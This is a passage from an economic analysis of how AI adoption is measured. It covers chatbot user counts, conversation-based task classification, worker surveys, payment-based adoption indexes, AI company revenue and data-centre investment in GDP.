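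The Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026) gives ChatGPT 1.2 billion weekly users as of September 29. An OpenAI executive repeated that number on November 2, and the Chinese-language IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) reports an increase of 200 million in two months. In early December the company still reported more than 1.2 billion users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Because these figures are rounded so coarsely, the real count could have risen by nearly 100 million between late September and early December, or hardly at all.

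Google, Meta and Microsoft have mostly published monthly user counts. In 2025, Google reported 650 million monthly users for its Gemini app, and Meta reported a billion for Meta AI, which it builds into WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. Microsoft told investors in October 2025 that its Copilot assistants had 150 million monthly users and that 900 million people used AI features in its products. These figures are too old to show current scale, but Microsoft's two figures show how much a user count can change depending on whether it covers people who open an assistant or people who use AI features in other software. Anthropic's usage reports give shares of conversations by task and country instead of a number of users.

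Adding these counts doesn't give the number of people using AI, because many people use several services. In a town of 1,000 people, 600 might use ChatGPT, 400 Gemini and 300 Copilot. Those counts add up to 1,300, but the number of people using at least one of them is between 600, the largest single count, and 1,000, the whole population. Only a survey that asks the same people about every service can narrow that range.

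Even one company's count can include the same person twice. In December 2026, social media posts drew attention to a footnote in the 2025 ChatGPT study. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* explains that OpenAI counted logged-in users by their login credentials and logged-out visitors by cookies, small files that a website stores in a browser. Someone with two accounts counts twice. Someone who visits without logging in may also count twice if they use both a phone and a laptop, or delete their cookies and return. The study's researchers acknowledged that the count could exceed the number of distinct people. It isn't clear when OpenAI began to include logged-out visitors in its public figures, or whether it still counts this way.

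The size of the overcount depends on numbers that OpenAI hasn't published. If a fifth of the 1.2 billion were cookies, and each logged-out person had two, 240 million cookies would represent 120 million people. The total would then be 1.08 billion, or 10 percent lower. ChatGPT's count also misses some people, since a family may share one account, and it excludes those who use OpenAI's models only through another company's product.

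Software agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, further weaken the link between the number of users and the amount of activity. An account that runs several agents overnight and produces a week's worth of code counts as one active user, the same as an account that asks a single question.

### Personal and work use

A user count also combines people planning holidays with people writing reports for an employer. Chatterji and colleagues separated these uses by having a language model label a random sample of messages as related to paid work or not. The split is therefore an estimate, although OpenAI knows the exact total number of messages.

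| Daily ChatGPT messages, consumer plans | June 2024 | June 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 213 million (47%) | 716 million (27%) | 3.4 times |
| Other | 238 million (53%) | 1,911 million (73%) | 8.0 times |
| Total | 451 million | 2,627 million | 5.8 times |

The share of ChatGPT messages sent for work fell mainly because existing users changed how they used it, and much less because new users used it differently. In July 2025, the average user sent about 26 messages a week, about seven of them for work if the work share was the same as in June.

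These figures leave out the plans that OpenAI sells to businesses and schools, so 27 percent is too low for ChatGPT as a whole. Users of the consumer plans are also unusually young. People under 26 sent nearly half of all messages from adults.

### From conversations to task statistics

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, were the first to turn conversation records into statistics on tasks across the economy. In the study that began the Anthropic Economic Index, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, used four steps:

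1. **Sampling.** They took one million conversations from Claude's free and Pro plans in December 2024 and January 2025. They excluded business customers.
2. **Privacy filtering.** A tool called Clio used Claude to analyze the conversations and gave the researchers only aggregated results. A task appeared in the results only if it came up in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts.
3. **Classification.** The O*NET database contains nearly 20,000 task statements, too many to compare with every conversation. Clio arranged them in a tree that ran from broad groups to single tasks, then followed the branches to the task that best matched each conversation.
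4. **Aggregation.** O*NET links tasks to occupations, so the researchers could add up conversations by occupation and compare the results with US employment.

Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2 percent of conversations, and arts, design and media for 10.3 percent. The researchers also reported that about 36 percent of occupations used AI for at least a quarter of their tasks, and about 4 percent for at least three-quarters.

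Those last two figures aren't adoption rates, because a task counted as "used" if it passed the threshold of 15 conversations, whatever share of workers used Claude for it. The users didn't have to hold the job, either. Handa and colleagues point out that a question about nutrition may come from a dietitian or from someone on a diet. The threshold also makes the result depend on sample size. A task that comes up ten times in a million conversations falls short, but it would probably pass in a sample of two million.

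For OpenAI's study, Chatterji and colleagues took one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. They excluded people who had opted out of having their messages used for training, had given an age under 18 or weren't logged in. One program removed personal details, and others classified each message using earlier messages as context. No human read the messages. Writing made up 40 percent of work messages in June 2025, and about two-thirds of writing requests were for changes to the user's own text.

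Chatterji and colleagues contrast the 4.2 percent of ChatGPT messages that concerned programming with 33 percent of work-related Claude conversations. The ChatGPT figure is a share of all messages, of which 27 percent were for work. Even if all the programming messages were for work, they would make up about 16 percent of work messages (4.2 ÷ 27). The gap between the services is therefore real, but closer to twofold than eightfold.

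The third large dataset comes from a 2025 study of Microsoft's Copilot by Tomlinson and colleagues. According to Bick and colleagues, the study treats each conversation as one unit, as Anthropic does, but can assign a conversation to several work activities and divide its weight equally among them.

Results can also depend on which model classifies the conversations. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) divided conversations from August 2025 into automation, in which people hand a task to Claude, and augmentation, in which they work on it with Claude. One version of Claude classified 49 percent of the conversations as automation, while an older version classified 45 percent of the same conversations that way. Both versions showed a rise in delegation since the previous report, but the claim that automation had exceeded augmentation for the first time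 may depend on which version is used.

### A replication with public data

Outsiders can't check these results directly because the companies keep the conversations private. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) repeats the analysis with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who shared them in return for free access to ChatGPT models.

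Somerstep and colleagues began with 1.67 million distinct English conversations, and an open model classified 47.2 percent of them as relevant to work. This nearly matches OpenAI's figure of 47 percent for June 2024. They also say that OpenAI found a higher share in 2025, but OpenAI's table shows a fall to 27 percent.

A model then summarized each relevant conversation, and a second program found the three O*NET tasks with the most similar wording. Another model discarded poor matches, which left 15 percent of the conversations without a matching task. Like Anthropic, the researchers found that computing, business and the arts had larger shares of AI use than of employment, and that legal work had the least AI use of any white-collar field.

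The replication also differed from Anthropic's results. Arts occupations ranked first, ahead of computing. Protective services, such as policing, had a surprisingly large share because O*NET lists translation among their tasks, so a request to translate a letter could count as police work. Only 0.4 percent of occupations showed AI use in at least three-quarters of their tasks, a tenth of Anthropic's figure, although the smaller sample and a different threshold make the two hard to compare.

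The replication also found that text matching follows the O*NET categories only loosely. Somerstep and colleagues tested whether tasks that their program rated as similar were also close together in the O*NET hierarchy. The correlation was 0.25 for their program and 0.2 for the text-matching model Anthropic had used.

### A comparison with what workers report

The most thorough test compares the company data with the RPS, the survey that asks workers which of their occupation's ten most important tasks they do with generative AI. Bick and colleagues calculated how AI use was distributed across 332 O*NET work activities in the RPS and in the data from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. One of the economists, David Deming, had also worked on OpenAI's ChatGPT study.

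Across the 332 activities, the shares in every pair of sources had a correlation below 0.4, on a scale where 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Sources compared | Correlation, 332 activities | Rank correlation, 332 activities | Correlation, 9 broad groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPS and OpenAI | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| RPS and Anthropic | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
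| RPS and Microsoft | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Anthropic and Microsoft | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.04 |

The rank correlations, which compare only the order of the activities, are considerably higher. The order from most to least common is fairly similar across the companies' data. The data differ mostly in the size of a few very large categories, which dominate an ordinary correlation. Grouping the activities improves the match between OpenAI and Anthropic but does little for Microsoft. Nine groups are too few for a precise estimate.

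Use is much more concentrated in the company data than in the survey. The ten largest activities account for 46 percent of use at Anthropic, 53 percent at OpenAI and 61 percent at Microsoft, compared with 22 percent in the RPS. The next table shows the largest activity in each source and the share of US workers whose occupation includes that activity in O*NET.

| Activity | RPS | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft | Workers |
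|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing documents | 0.1% | 15.1% | 3.7% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Designing computer systems and software | 2.0% | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.1% | 11.5% |
| Gathering information | 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 23.2% | 6.6% |
| Directing an organization's operations | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 43.0% |

For each company, a single activity accounts for at least half of the total disagreement with the survey (RPS), measured by squared differences. For OpenAI, that activity is editing, which accounts for 50 percent.

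### Why the classifier needs to know the job

Far more than 2.4 percent of workers edit text. O*NET lists editing as a separate activity for only a few occupations and otherwise treats it as part of larger tasks, such as preparing reports or drafting legal documents. A lawyer who asks ChatGPT to tighten a contract is drafting a legal document by O*NET's definitions, but a classifier given only the text is likely to label the request as editing.

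Bick and colleagues give the example of an economics professor who asks for help analyzing data. The right O*NET task for that occupation is "Research topics in area of expertise", but a classifier without information about the user's job may assign the conversation to a data analysis task that O*NET doesn't list for economics professors. Classifiers therefore group conversations from many occupations under general activities, and the broader tasks those conversations were part of appear almost unused.

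The error then carries over into occupation statistics. If the lawyer's request is classified as editing, aggregation attributes it to editors and other occupations with that task. Several studies of AI and employment, including one by Anthropic researchers and another by the Budget Lab at Yale, have used occupation figures built this way as proxies for AI exposure. Bick and colleagues think these proxies are probably inaccurate.

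A perfect classifier still wouldn't turn shares of conversations into adoption rates. Bick and colleagues write the number of chats about task *t* as:

C(t) = ω(t) × a(t) × n(t)

Here ω is the task's share of all work, a is the share of that work for which people use AI, and n is the number of chats each use requires. Suppose 100 workers write newsletters and half of them use AI, with two chats each. Another 400 workers fix software, and a tenth of them use AI, with ten chats each. Newsletters produce 100 chats and software produces 400, so software accounts for 80 percent of the chats despite its lower adoption rate. Company records contain no information on workers who don't use AI, so adoption rates can't be calculated from those records alone.

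The survey also has flaws. Its ten-task lists gave most people who edit no way to report editing, so the RPS share of 0.1 percent for editing reflects O*NET as much as OpenAI's 15.1 percent does. The Anthropic data is also older, released in March 2025, while the surveys ran from August 2025 to May 2026. When earlier RPS surveys asked about basic activities, writing ranked first, as it did in OpenAI's data on work messages. The two approaches therefore agree better when researchers ask what people do with AI than when they ask which part of a job it serves.

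### What the records measure well

Conversation records are good evidence of what people ask AI to do and how they go about it. They don't rely on people's memories or estimates, and a million conversations can reveal activities too rare for a survey of 5,000 people. They also show the effect of new features quickly. Appel and colleagues found that the share of conversations about searching databases and similar sources rose from 0.03 to 0.49 percent within months of Anthropic adding web search to Claude.

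Records from employers' accounts can supply some of the missing information about jobs. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,764 organizations that used ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large employers. It linked 17.4 million messages to job titles in the organizations' records. Six months after their employers adopted the product, early-career workers sent many more messages than senior staff, and marketing and communications staff sent more than executives. Uses ranged from writing and summarizing to legal work and finance.

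These results describe only organizations that bought one product. The records lack usable job titles for some workers, and they give each title at only one point in time. Among US public companies, adopters were larger and spent more on research than the others. The comparison group may include firms that use Claude or Gemini, or whose employees have personal ChatGPT accounts, so the data can't show what share of firms use AI.

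### Country rankings

AI companies can see where their users are, which makes their records attractive for comparing countries. Anthropic's usage index divides a country's share of Claude conversations by its share of the working-age population, so a value of 1 means the two shares are equal. In August 2025, Appel and colleagues found the highest values in Israel (7.0), Singapore (4.6), Australia (4.1), New Zealand (4.05) and South Korea (3.7).

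India had the second-largest share of conversations, at 7.2 percent, but its index was 0.27. These figures imply that India has about 27 percent of the working-age people in the calculation, compared with about a fifth of the world's. The index must therefore omit some populous countries, most likely including China, where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Adding them would raise every other country's index but leave the order of those countries unchanged. The United States had 21.6 percent of conversations, and its index works out to about 3.6, just outside the top five.

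Microsoft's figures place the United States much lower. Its report on the second half of 2025 ranked the country 24th, with 28.3 percent of working-age people using generative AI, while the United Arab Emirates came first with 64 percent. Microsoft estimates how many people use any of about 20 AI services, including several Chinese and Russian ones. Anthropic measures only how much people use Claude, an American product that is especially popular with programmers. A country with a modest number of heavy Claude users can therefore rank high on Anthropic's index and low on Microsoft's.

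OpenAI publishes only a ranking, based on ChatGPT messages per person on consumer plans. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compared all three companies' figures with a measure of how much of each country's work AI could assist. This measure explained 77 percent of the variation in Claude use, 81 percent in OpenAI's ranking and 61 percent in Microsoft's adoption rate. It added almost no explanatory power once the researchers included national income and the share of office jobs. All three sources thus support the broad conclusion that rich countries with many office workers use AI more.

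Claude use per person and Microsoft's adoption measure differ greatly on the size of the gap between countries. In the same analysis, a rise of 0.10 in exposure, a little under half the distance between the lowest and highest countries, is associated with 12 times as much Claude use per person but only 20 percentage points more adoption on Microsoft's measure. A difference between 10 and 30 percent adoption, for example, is threefold. Claude data are suitable for ranking countries by how intensively they use Claude, but they exaggerate the differences in how many people use AI.

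### Token counts

Companies also report how many tokens their models process. A token is a unit of text, roughly three-quarters of an English word. *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (Willison, 2025) reports figures that OpenAI gave at its developer conference in October 2025. Over two years, weekly ChatGPT users had risen from 100 million to 800 million, and tokens processed through its application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software use the models, from 200 million to 6 billion a minute.

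OpenAI's API tokens grew 30-fold while ChatGPT users grew eightfold. These figures can't be used to calculate tokens per user, because the API's tokens are generated by developers, not ChatGPT users. OpenAI's developer counts aren't comparable over time. The 2023 figure was 2 million developers a week, while the 4 million on OpenAI's page for 2025 are developers who "have built with OpenAI", apparently at any time.

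Token counts can rise sharply without any new users because tasks differ so much in length. A short question and its answer might take 500 tokens. An agent repairing a program might work through 40 steps and reread 20,000 tokens of code and notes at each step, for a total of 800,000. A programmer who switches from asking such questions to delegating such repairs would use 1,600 times as many tokens per task. Token counts also rise when models reason at length before answering or when programs send requests automatically.

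Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues found that the amount of text ChatGPT Enterprise produced increased about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. About half of the increase came from existing customers, meaning organizations that had adopted it by June 2025. The amount of text it produced for them grew nearly fourfold. Agents contributed little to this growth. More employees using ChatGPT, more messages from each of them and longer answers could all have contributed, but the total number of tokens can't distinguish between these causes.

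### Size and direction of the errors

A company's count of active users is probably higher than the number of people who use its service, by an amount outsiders can't estimate, and lower than the number of people who use any AI. Both errors matter much less than treating a worldwide count of mostly personal use as evidence about American workplaces.

Growth in the volume of use greatly overstates how fast AI is reaching new workers. Work messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans more than tripled in the year to June 2025. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of US workers using generative AI for their jobs rose by only about an eighth, from 33.3 to 37.4 percent, in the RPS. Both figures can be correct because ChatGPT was also growing abroad and existing users were sending more messages.

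National adoption rates from company data may instead be too low. Microsoft's figure for the United States, 28.3 percent, is less than half the 60.8 percent of adults who reported using generative AI in the August 2026 RPS. The RPS figure is up to a year newer and probably somewhat too high because of its online panel, but those differences seem too small to explain the whole gap, so company data of this kind probably miss a good deal of use.

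Task statistics have the largest relative errors. Under O*NET's own definitions, OpenAI's share for editing is about 150 times the share in the RPS. The share for directing an organization's operations is close to zero in all three companies' data. Errors for broad groups of tasks are smaller, at least for OpenAI and Anthropic. If a company changes its classifier between two reports, a difference of about 4 points between them may not reflect any change in how people use AI.

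## Payments, revenue and investment

Payment records don't depend on anyone's memory or on how a question is worded, and they count a firm once even if it buys 500 accounts. But they show only what buyers spend, and spending on AI has grown much faster than the number of buyers.

### The Ramp AI Index

Ramp builds its index from its customers' card payments, invoices and bank transfers. Its software identifies AI products from merchants' names and the items on receipts and bills. A business counts as an adopter in any month it pays any amount for an AI product. Taken literally, this rule counts a firm that pays for a full year upfront as an adopter in only one of the twelve months.

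In September 2026, 55.9 percent of Ramp's customers were adopters, up 12.1 points from a year earlier, and the rate rose to 56.8 percent in October. September rates ranged from 33.0 percent in accommodation and food services to 79.9 percent in the information sector, which includes software and publishing. Across all sectors, 43.8 percent of customers paid Anthropic and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI. Those shares add up to 84.4 percent, so at least 28.5 percent must have paid both. Adding the two customer counts would overstate the number of adopters by at least half.

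The FRED Blog points out that the index leaves out free tools, AI features inside other software and differences in how much firms use AI. A built-in feature appears on a receipt only if the vendor charges for it separately.

A bigger problem is that Ramp's customers differ from other American firms. They are typically larger, grow faster and adopt technology sooner, although software startups make up less than 10 percent of them, according to Ramp, and the largest groups include health care, manufacturing and construction. Ramp calls the objection "a fair criticism" but replies that its index may still understate adoption. That reply applies to AI use, not to the share of businesses that pay for it.

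Ramp publishes rates by firm size and sector so that researchers can apply their own weights. In September the rate was 50.0 percent for small businesses, 62.5 percent for medium-sized ones and 65.7 percent for large ones. Ramp's summer report, as the trade publication TechInformed describes it, defines small businesses as those with fewer than 25 employees and puts those with 100 or more in a separate group. If the index uses the same groups, the firm-size shares that Allen gives can replace Ramp's mix of customers. Those shares don't divide firms with fewer than 50 employees any further, so this calculation gives all of them the small-business rate:

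0.95 × 50.0 + 0.026 × 62.5 + 0.024 × 65.7 ≈ 51

Weighting by jobs gives about 61 percent instead. Correcting for size therefore removes only about 5 points of the 31-point gap between Ramp's rate and the BTOS rate of 24.6 percent in early October. Differences in sector don't explain the rest. Ramp's rate for manufacturing was 60.9 percent, while the BTOS rate was about 12 percent in late 2025. Even if the BTOS rate has doubled since then, manufacturers on Ramp are still two and a half times as likely to pay for AI as manufacturers overall are to use it.

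Changes in the customer base can also move the index. Ramp covered about 70,000 businesses in the summer and 85,000 in the fall. Suppose that 56 percent of the first 70,000 paid for AI but only 50 percent of the 15,000 newcomers did. The combined rate would be 54.9 percent, about a point lower, even though no firm had given up AI. New customers may have lowered the rate in this way in 2026, since Ramp's summer report gave 56 percent for July and the index now gives 55.2 percent for August. For a separate index of business spending, Ramp compares only businesses active in consecutive months and removes the effects of customers joining or leaving, but its published method for the AI index includes no such step.

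Payments that are recorded late cause further revisions. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported that monthly AI spending per employee among the top 1 percent of spenders fell by 9.7 percent in August, from $7,976 to $7,205, and suggested that falling prices might be responsible. After more transactions arrived, Ramp raised the August figure to $8,568, above the $7,976 it had reported for July.

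### What AI companies earn

The most reliable revenue figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26 to prepare for selling shares to the public, and from an amendment a week later. A company is legally liable for false statements in such a filing, and an outside auditor must examine its annual accounts, though usually not its quarterly ones.

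Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, cites Anthropic's filing for revenue of $4.6 billion in all of 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

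OpenAI's figures come from press reports. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* cites a person familiar with what the company told investors and puts the increase at nearly 50 percent.

Run-rate revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Anthropic's was $9 billion at the end of 2025, about twice what the company had earned that year. It was also a poor forecast, because Anthropic earned more than three and a half times that amount in the next nine months. Multiplying by twelve also magnifies any unusual revenue in that month. If a customer spends $300 million on a one-off project in December, the run rate rises by $3.6 billion.

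Run rates reported in the press can also be wrong. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, October 2026) put the company's run rate at $50 billion, which means that earlier reports were about 40 percent too high. *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same figure for the end of September and the end of November. Revenue of $10 billion for July through September corresponds to only $40 billion a year. The two figures can both be right if monthly revenue rose from about $2.5 billion in July to $4.2 billion in September, but that would mean revenue grew by two-thirds in two months and then did not grow in the next two.

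**Gross and net booking.** Many customers buy Claude through a cloud company, which keeps part of the price. Suppose a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20. Anthropic can book $100 as revenue and $20 as a cost (gross), or book $80 as revenue (net). Its profit is the same either way. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* warns that Anthropic's gross figures look larger than those of companies that report net. If a third of sales went through cloud companies on these hypothetical terms, total revenue would be about 7 percent higher under gross booking than under net.

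Adding up AI companies' revenue can count the same dollar more than once. A programmer might pay $50 for a coding tool whose maker pays $30 to a model company, which in turn pays $20 to a cloud company. Together, the three companies report $100 of revenue from a $50 purchase. Microsoft booked $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the quarter that ended in September, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). That equals everything OpenAI's customers paid it in the quarter, so adding the two companies' AI revenue would count about $10 billion twice. OpenAI accounts for around 70 percent of Microsoft's AI revenue, according to *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026).

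**Revenue funded by investors.** OpenAI also has to pay salaries and other suppliers, so it must cover part of its costs with money from investors, including Microsoft. In its fiscal year to June 2026, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion from OpenAI, including a share of OpenAI's revenue, and OpenAI still owed it $6.0 billion at the end of the year (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). Such revenue measures demand for computing power, but it isn't independent evidence that businesses elsewhere value AI. Smaller customers can depend on investors too. In Ramp's summer report, the median venture-backed business that paid for AI spent $76 per employee a month, compared with $7 at businesses owned by private equity firms.

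Anthropic's $17.0 billion is worldwide revenue. The United States accounted for 21.6 percent of Claude conversations in August 2025. If its share of revenue were the same, American customers would have paid $3.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026; at 60 percent, they would have paid $10.2 billion. The true share is probably well above 21.6 percent, because conversations include free use and leave out most of the software that calls Claude automatically. Anthropic also estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 to $2.3 billion.

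### Splitting revenue into users, use and price

Revenue is the product of three quantities:

revenue = number of users × use per user × price per unit of use

The same change in revenue can therefore come from very different changes in diffusion. In this invented market, the users are firms and use is measured in millions of tokens.

| | Firms paying | Millions of tokens per firm | Price per million tokens | Monthly revenue |
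|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 200 | $1.00 | $20,000 |
| Case A, a year later | 102 | 1,176 | $0.50 | $60,000 |
| Case B, a year later | 100 | 400 | $0.50 | $20,000 |

At the start, 99 firms spend $100 each on AI and a software company spends $10,100. In case A, two more firms start paying $100, and the software company hands most of its programming to agents and spends $49,900. Revenue triples, but the number of adopting firms rises by only 2 percent and the median adopter still spends $100. In case B, every firm doubles its use and the price halves, so revenue stays the same. An analyst with only revenue data would see rapid growth in case A and no growth in case B.

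Case A resembles Anthropic's recent history. Its revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while Ramp's adoption rate rose by 28 percent, from 43.8 to 55.9 percent. Anthropic also took customers from competitors and sold more abroad, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. Net revenue retention is a more direct measure. It compares what a company's customers from a year ago pay now with what they paid then, and Sacra puts it at about 900 percent for Anthropic. If that figure covers all customers over the same year, those who were already paying at the start of the year account for roughly three-quarters of current revenue (9 ÷ 12).

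An adoption rate can stay flat during a boom of this kind. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* reported that the rate was stuck at 45 percent in November 2025 and asked whether the bubble was popping. The figures from Anthropic's filing imply revenue of $2.0 billion in that quarter, and its revenue in the next quarter was $4.7 billion.

Prices have moved much as in Case B. Among businesses that use Ramp's tool for managing token spending, the average price of a million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.56 in late October. A business that paid these average prices and doubled its use over those seven months would have spent about 3 percent less. Between late September and late October, token volume rose by 37.1 percent and spending by only 8.9 percent, which implies that the average price of a token fell by 21 percent. Ramp's own price series, which covers only OpenAI and Anthropic,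 fell by 27 percent.

The average price per token fell partly because of price cuts and partly because businesses switched to cheaper models. The most advanced models' share of tokens dropped from 53 percent in August to 45 percent in September. A token from a weaker model may do less work, so the price of a finished task may have fallen less than the price per token. Anthropic's revenue figures better separate the effect of price cuts from that of switching. The company estimates that lower prices on new models and contract discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52 percent instead of 47.

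### A few buyers and one occupation

Average spending is a poor guide to what a typical customer spends. Even among the top 10 percent of spenders on Ramp, the median in September 2026 was $813 per employee, less than a tenth of the median for the top 1 percent.

Ramp writes that the top 1 percent of firms account for the "vast majority" of what businesses pay the model companies. Spending per employee can't establish that, because a firm with five programmers can rank in the top 1 percent and still have a small bill. In the summer report, small firms spent a median of $23 per employee, compared with $3 at firms with at least 100 employees. Anthropic's filing gives better evidence. About 11,900 customers, each bringing in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, supplied 74 percent of revenue, an average of $2.2 million each. Around 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest,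 an average of about $230 each.

The five largest customers accounted for about 25 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Their share was 21 percent in the third quarter, which implies about 29 percent in the first half if the five were the same. Revenue may therefore be becoming less concentrated among the largest buyers, though about a quarter of it still depends on decisions at a few companies.

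Much of the heavy spending goes to software development. Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026, which Futurum Group attributes mainly to large organizations and to Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits programs. Claude Code's run rate was $2.5 billion in February, about 13 percent of Anthropic's annualized first-quarter revenue. This share is a lower bound on Anthropic's income from programming, since many developers use Claude through other companies' tools.

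Ramp's data fit this account. Firms that adopted AI employed more engineers than other firms even before adopting it, and Ramp suggested that the apparent dip in August was partly due to engineers taking summer vacations. Coding agents also produce large bills because they use so many tokens per task. Allen raises the possibility that token use in a few areas, such as software engineering, could be enough to justify the investment in AI infrastructure. If so, AI companies could earn an adequate return while most other workers used AI only lightly, and their success would be weak evidence that AI had spread through the rest of the economy.

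### Data centers and expected demand

Companies build data centers and fill them with servers well before customers can run models there. Investment therefore measures how much use the investors expect, and it can be high in a year when use is low.

Anthropic's commitments show how far ahead these decisions run. The company has agreed to spend about $895 billion on purchases and leases, mostly for computing. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within a year, about four times its third-quarter revenue. At the end of September, customers' contracts guaranteed Anthropic only $13.8 billion of future revenue, less than its revenue for the previous three months. Kahn (2026) writes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the customers can leave at any time. The commitments are good evidence of what Anthropic expects, but they don't indicate whether its customers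 will want that much computing.

Investment data are imprecise even as a measure of expectations. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) compares several series. Capital spending by the largest technology companies includes much that is unrelated to AI. At Amazon, the biggest spender, servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of the property and equipment on its books at the end of 2025, because the company also owns warehouses and delivery networks. The capital spending series also leaves out a growing amount of AI investment, since companies increasingly lease data centers built by others.

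Official statistics divide the spending differently. The Census Bureau measures construction of data centers, but the buildings cost less than the equipment inside them. BEA measures investment in computers, which includes ordinary office machines. Researchers can estimate the AI part by extending the pre-2023 trend and counting any investment above it as AI. This estimate becomes less reliable each year as other changes also push investment away from the old trend. A slowdown would also be hard to interpret because, as Soto and colleagues note, it could mean that builders had met demand, investors expected lower returns or borrowing had become harder.

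### How AI enters GDP

Investment counts toward GDP, but imports are subtracted. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a data center, $700 million of it on imported servers and $300 million on American builders and electricians. Investment rises by $1 billion and net exports fall by $700 million, so GDP rises by $300 million. Using the $1 billion as the data center's contribution to GDP would overstate it more than threefold.

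Soto and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, estimated the contribution in July 2026. They added up software, data centers, power facilities and computer equipment, then adjusted for trade in computers and parts. For each category, the contribution to annualized GDP growth, in percentage points, is:

C = s₀ × 400r + s₁ × [100((1 + g)⁴ − 1) − 400g]

Here s₀ and s₁ are the category's shares of GDP in the previous and current quarters, r is the category's real growth during the quarter, and g is real GDP growth. The first term accounts for nearly all of the contribution. If computer investment is 1 percent of GDP and grows by 10 percent in a quarter, the first term is 0.01 × 400 × 0.1 = 0.4 points. The second term, which allows for compounding, adds only 0.0006 points if GDP grows by 1 percent in the quarter.

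Because some imported computers go to households, the economists multiply computer imports by the share of capital goods in all imports of capital and consumer goods. If computer imports were also 1 percent of GDP, grew by 10 percent and had a multiplier of 0.6, they would subtract 0.24 points and leave a net contribution of 0.16. But that multiplier reflects trade in everything from aircraft to clothing. If businesses bought nine-tenths of the imported computers, the correct subtraction would be 0.36 points, leaving a net contribution of 0.04. The method could therefore overstate AI's contribution during a boom in server imports.

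The economists found that these categories contributed meaningfully to growth from the start of 2025 through the first quarter of 2026, with software and computer equipment adding the most. The net effect varied considerably from quarter to quarter, and surges in imports offset much of the gross investment. The total is also approximate because it includes software and electrical equipment unrelated to AI but leaves out communication equipment, some of which goes into data centers.

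Most AI that businesses buy does not appear separately in GDP. GDP counts final products, and AI is usually an intermediate input, something a firm uses up in making what it sells. Suppose a law firm charges a family $10,000 to settle an estate and spends $500 of that on AI. The family's payment adds $10,000 to GDP, which already includes the $500. If the firm would have charged the same without AI, GDP is no higher, and $500 of value added shifts from the law firm to the AI company. If AI instead frees the lawyers to settle a second estate, GDP rises by another $10,000, but the accounts record it as legal services.

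A household's chatbot subscription counts as final consumption, and a sale to a foreign customer counts as an export. Usage charges, which businesses mostly pay, supplied 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Much of the company's American revenue therefore appears in GDP only as part of its customers' output.

### How wrong the dollar figures can be

Ramp's index overstates the share of American businesses that pay for AI. In the winter of 2025–26, between 23 and 41 percent of firms used AI in a business function or in workers' tasks. If that range has since risen by 7 points, as the BTOS rate did, it is now 30 to 48 percent. Few firms pay for AI that nobody uses, so Ramp's September rate was probably at least 8 points too high and could have been 26 points too high. The error is larger if many firms use only free tools. In June 2026, Ramp's *How much does it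 cost to be AI-pilled?* described the share of businesses using AI as "rapidly approaching 100%". At the past year's pace, even the share among Ramp's customers would take more than three years to reach 100 percent.

The index's growth is harder to fault. It rose 12.1 points in a year, compared with 8 points in the BTOS, but from a higher level. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, the implied speed of adoption is almost the same, at 0.49 a year for the index and 0.50 for the BTOS, even though the share of firms that have adopted AI is twice as high in the index.

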